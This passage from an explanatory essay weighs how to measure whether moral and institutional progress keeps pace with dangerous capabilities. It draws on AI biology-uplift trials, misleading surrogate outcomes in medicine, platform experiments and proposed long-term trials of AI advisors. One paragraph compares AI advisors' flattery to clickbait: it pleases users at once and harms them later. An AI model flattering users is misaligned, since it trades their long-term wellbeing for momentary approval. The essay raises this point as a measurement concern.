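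| Conduct of the most dangerous few | Terrorism researchers and intelligence agencies | Fairly well for attacks, poorly for plans that people gave up |

Repeating the same laboratory trial every year with new AI models would make it easier to track the number of able actors. A reanalysis of the 2025 trial of novices suggests that the results could change quickly. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the AI models often gave the novices wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice was the main reason the novices failed, new models may already have removed much of that obstacle, but they probably haven't if the main reason was a lack of practical skill.

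Scores on written tests can't replace such trials. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between these scores and real danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants who had access to AI rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

An independent body could publish how long it takes to get from each serious warning to a rule that inspectors can enforce. It should keep counting the time for dangers that never get a rule. A country that keeps a promise not to build weapons it doesn't want has shown very little, so the most informative measure of compliance is the share of promises that countries keep the first time they would gain by breaking them.

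Average willingness to use violence can fall while extreme willingness becomes more common. Suppose that scores for willingness to use violence follow a bell curve, so about 1 person in 32,000 scores more than four standard deviations above the average. If the average falls by a tenth of a standard deviation and the spread grows by 10%, about 1 in 10,000 will score above that same level, three times as many as before, even though a survey that reported only the average would show progress.

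The most dangerous states are easier to watch than the most dangerous individuals because there are so few of them. When Williams and colleagues asked which events would change people's forecasts of nuclear catastrophe, the median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and the median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. Summits between rivals, which newspapers tend to report as progress, made no difference to the median forecast.

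### When an encouraging proxy misleads

Medicine has long experience of indicators that improve while patients get worse. These indicators are surrogate outcomes, measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for what patients care about, such as staying alive. Irregular heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death, so drugs that suppressed them seemed likely to save lives. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes trials published in 1989 and 1992 in which the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. A drug for severe sepsis brought more patients out of shock within 72 hours but also increased deaths.

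These are extreme cases, but milder exaggeration is common. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials that use a surrogate as their main outcome overstate benefits by more than 40%. It also describes rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that regulators approved because it lowered blood sugar. A later study followed 4,447 patients for about six years and found more hospital stays for heart failure and no overall reduction in cardiovascular risk.

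Technology companies face the same problem when they use a one-week experiment to predict what people will do in six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

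However, one exception they identified is changes to content quality. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted trashy videos, watch time was down after three weeks but up after three months.

AI advice probably belongs with these exceptions. Flattery, like clickbait, pleases people immediately, and the harm comes later, for example when a friend stops calling. Good ratings after one conversation are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a year of use. Other proxies in this field have similar weaknesses. People can approve a group statement that no council ever acts on, and a government can sign a treaty and then break it, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

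### Studies worth running

No published experiment has tested whether an AI advisor changes how people behave over a year. The April 2026 chatbot study, for instance, tracked opinions for two weeks. A better trial would randomly offer people a Socratic assistant, an ordinary chatbot or no new advisor, and follow them for 18 months. The researchers should preregister it by publishing their measures and analysis plan before they see any results.

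The main outcomes should be things people do. Researchers could overpay participants, apparently by mistake, and see who returns the money, or ask the other person in a quarrel whether the participant apologized. After a year, they should take the advisor away from half its users to see whether good habits last and whether people have lost the skill of deciding alone. Most of these tests need many participants. If 20% of participants keep the extra money, a study needs about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 16%.

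Many participants would also drop out or use other chatbots. In the eight-week novice trial, 25 of 153 people left early or missed too many sessions, and four in the group without AI admitted using it occasionally. If only 60% of those offered the advisor used it, and nobody else did, the trial would need almost three times as many participants. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning medical trials, adds an item that should apply here too, on whether the sample is large enough and the follow-up long enough to reveal harm.

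Trials would almost never be large enough to measure an effect on the most dangerous people. If one person in a million attempted mass murder each year, a trial would need about 47 million people in each group to detect a halving of that rate. Researchers could instead work with volunteers leaving prison after violent crimes. If 10% of them would otherwise be violent again within a year, detecting a halving would take only about 430 people in each group. Such a trial would still leave out people who refuse to volunteer, and results for robbers may not apply to fanatics.

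Deliberation tools need a different design because the unit that matters is the council or agency, so a council's consultation with 1,200 residents counts as only one observation. Governments could introduce a tool in 80 towns in random order, 20 every six months. At each stage, researchers would compare the towns that had it with those still waiting. Random order matters because the keenest councils would otherwise go first, and they might have acted without the tool. Beforehand, each town would list decisions it had been putting off. People who didn't know which towns had the tool would then judge how many of those decisions each town had adopted and funded. Agencies could do the same with overdue safety rules, which are closer to the dangers at issue.

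Retired diplomats could negotiate practice treaties with AI support for both sides, one side or neither, since nobody can randomly assign AI to real arms talks. Researchers would set each side's secret limits, so they would know whether a deal was possible and who had lied. The players should then go through several simulated years in which they could gain by cheating, because a quick agreement is another misleading proxy if it soon collapses. Crisis games could test AI advisors in the same way. Hellman wants to use war games that ended badly to estimate the likelihood of steps towards nuclear war that have never happened, and asks governments to declassify more of these games. Smaller real negotiations that recur every year, such as talks over fishing quotas, could then show whether the results hold outside a game.

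### Whose idea of progress

Critics may object that every measure of moral progress builds in its designer's values, and most indexes do. Suppose that over twenty years a country becomes less violent, more accepting of homosexuality and less religious. A secular liberal's index would rise on all three counts, while a religious conservative's might fall, even though both designers had the same facts and agreed that the decline in violence was progress.

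Researchers can reduce the influence of their own politics by reporting each change separately and letting readers weigh them. They can also ask people with opposed values to choose weights before seeing the data. A finding that holds under every set of weights is much harder to dismiss as a product of the author's politics.

Judging whether moral and institutional change is outpacing destructive capability requires a narrower measure, people's willingness to cause a catastrophe. Nearly everyone would welcome a fall in that willingness, but people would still disagree about some cases. If a nuclear power became unwilling to retaliate, a pacifist would see moral progress, while a believer in deterrence would see a greater risk of attack. A count of deaths can also hide the harm done to make people safer. El Salvador's homicide figures look like a clear success unless they are reported alongside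 the number of people imprisoned without a proper trial.

### Results that should change minds

People can easily explain away an unwelcome result after seeing it, so they should say in advance what evidence would change their views. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results of the novice biology trial before they came out, and then asked how the results had changed their views of the danger (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Researchers could do the same for the wider dispute. The dates and thresholds here are open to argument, but people should settle them before the evidence arrives.

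| Belief | Results that should weaken it | Results that should strengthen it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispositions are fixed | Two independent trials find better conduct a year after the advice or training ended, including among people with violent records | Opinions change in such trials, but conduct doesn't, or it soon returns to its old level |
| Institutions can keep up | No enforced international limit on the most capable AI by 2035; more states leave weapons treaties when a rival threatens them | An AI limit with outside inspectors by 2030; a threatened state keeps to a limit that costs it dearly |
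| AI will help restraint more than harm | Towns with deliberation tools adopt no more policies than the others; novices with AI start to succeed in the laboratory several times as often as those without | Better conduct lasts after a year of AI advice; treaties negotiated with AI support survive longer in simulations; software flaws stay open to attack for less time in total |

For the first row, the trials must measure how participants behave when they think nobody can catch them. Otherwise, someone who believes dispositions are fixed could reasonably reply that only the incentives had changed.

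A result should change someone's estimate more when it is much more likely under one view than under the other. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that AI advice can lastingly improve conduct. A good trial might succeed 80% of the time if AI advice can do this and 10% of the time if it can't. Success should raise her estimate to about 67%, and failure should lower it to about 5%.

Some tests are much more informative if they turn out one way than the other. Experts in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about a quarter, but they gave only a 15% chance that governments would decide within three years to set one up. If governments decide to do so by late 2027, that would count against pessimism about institutions. If they don't, only people who had predicted success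 should change their minds by much, because most of the experts expected that result.
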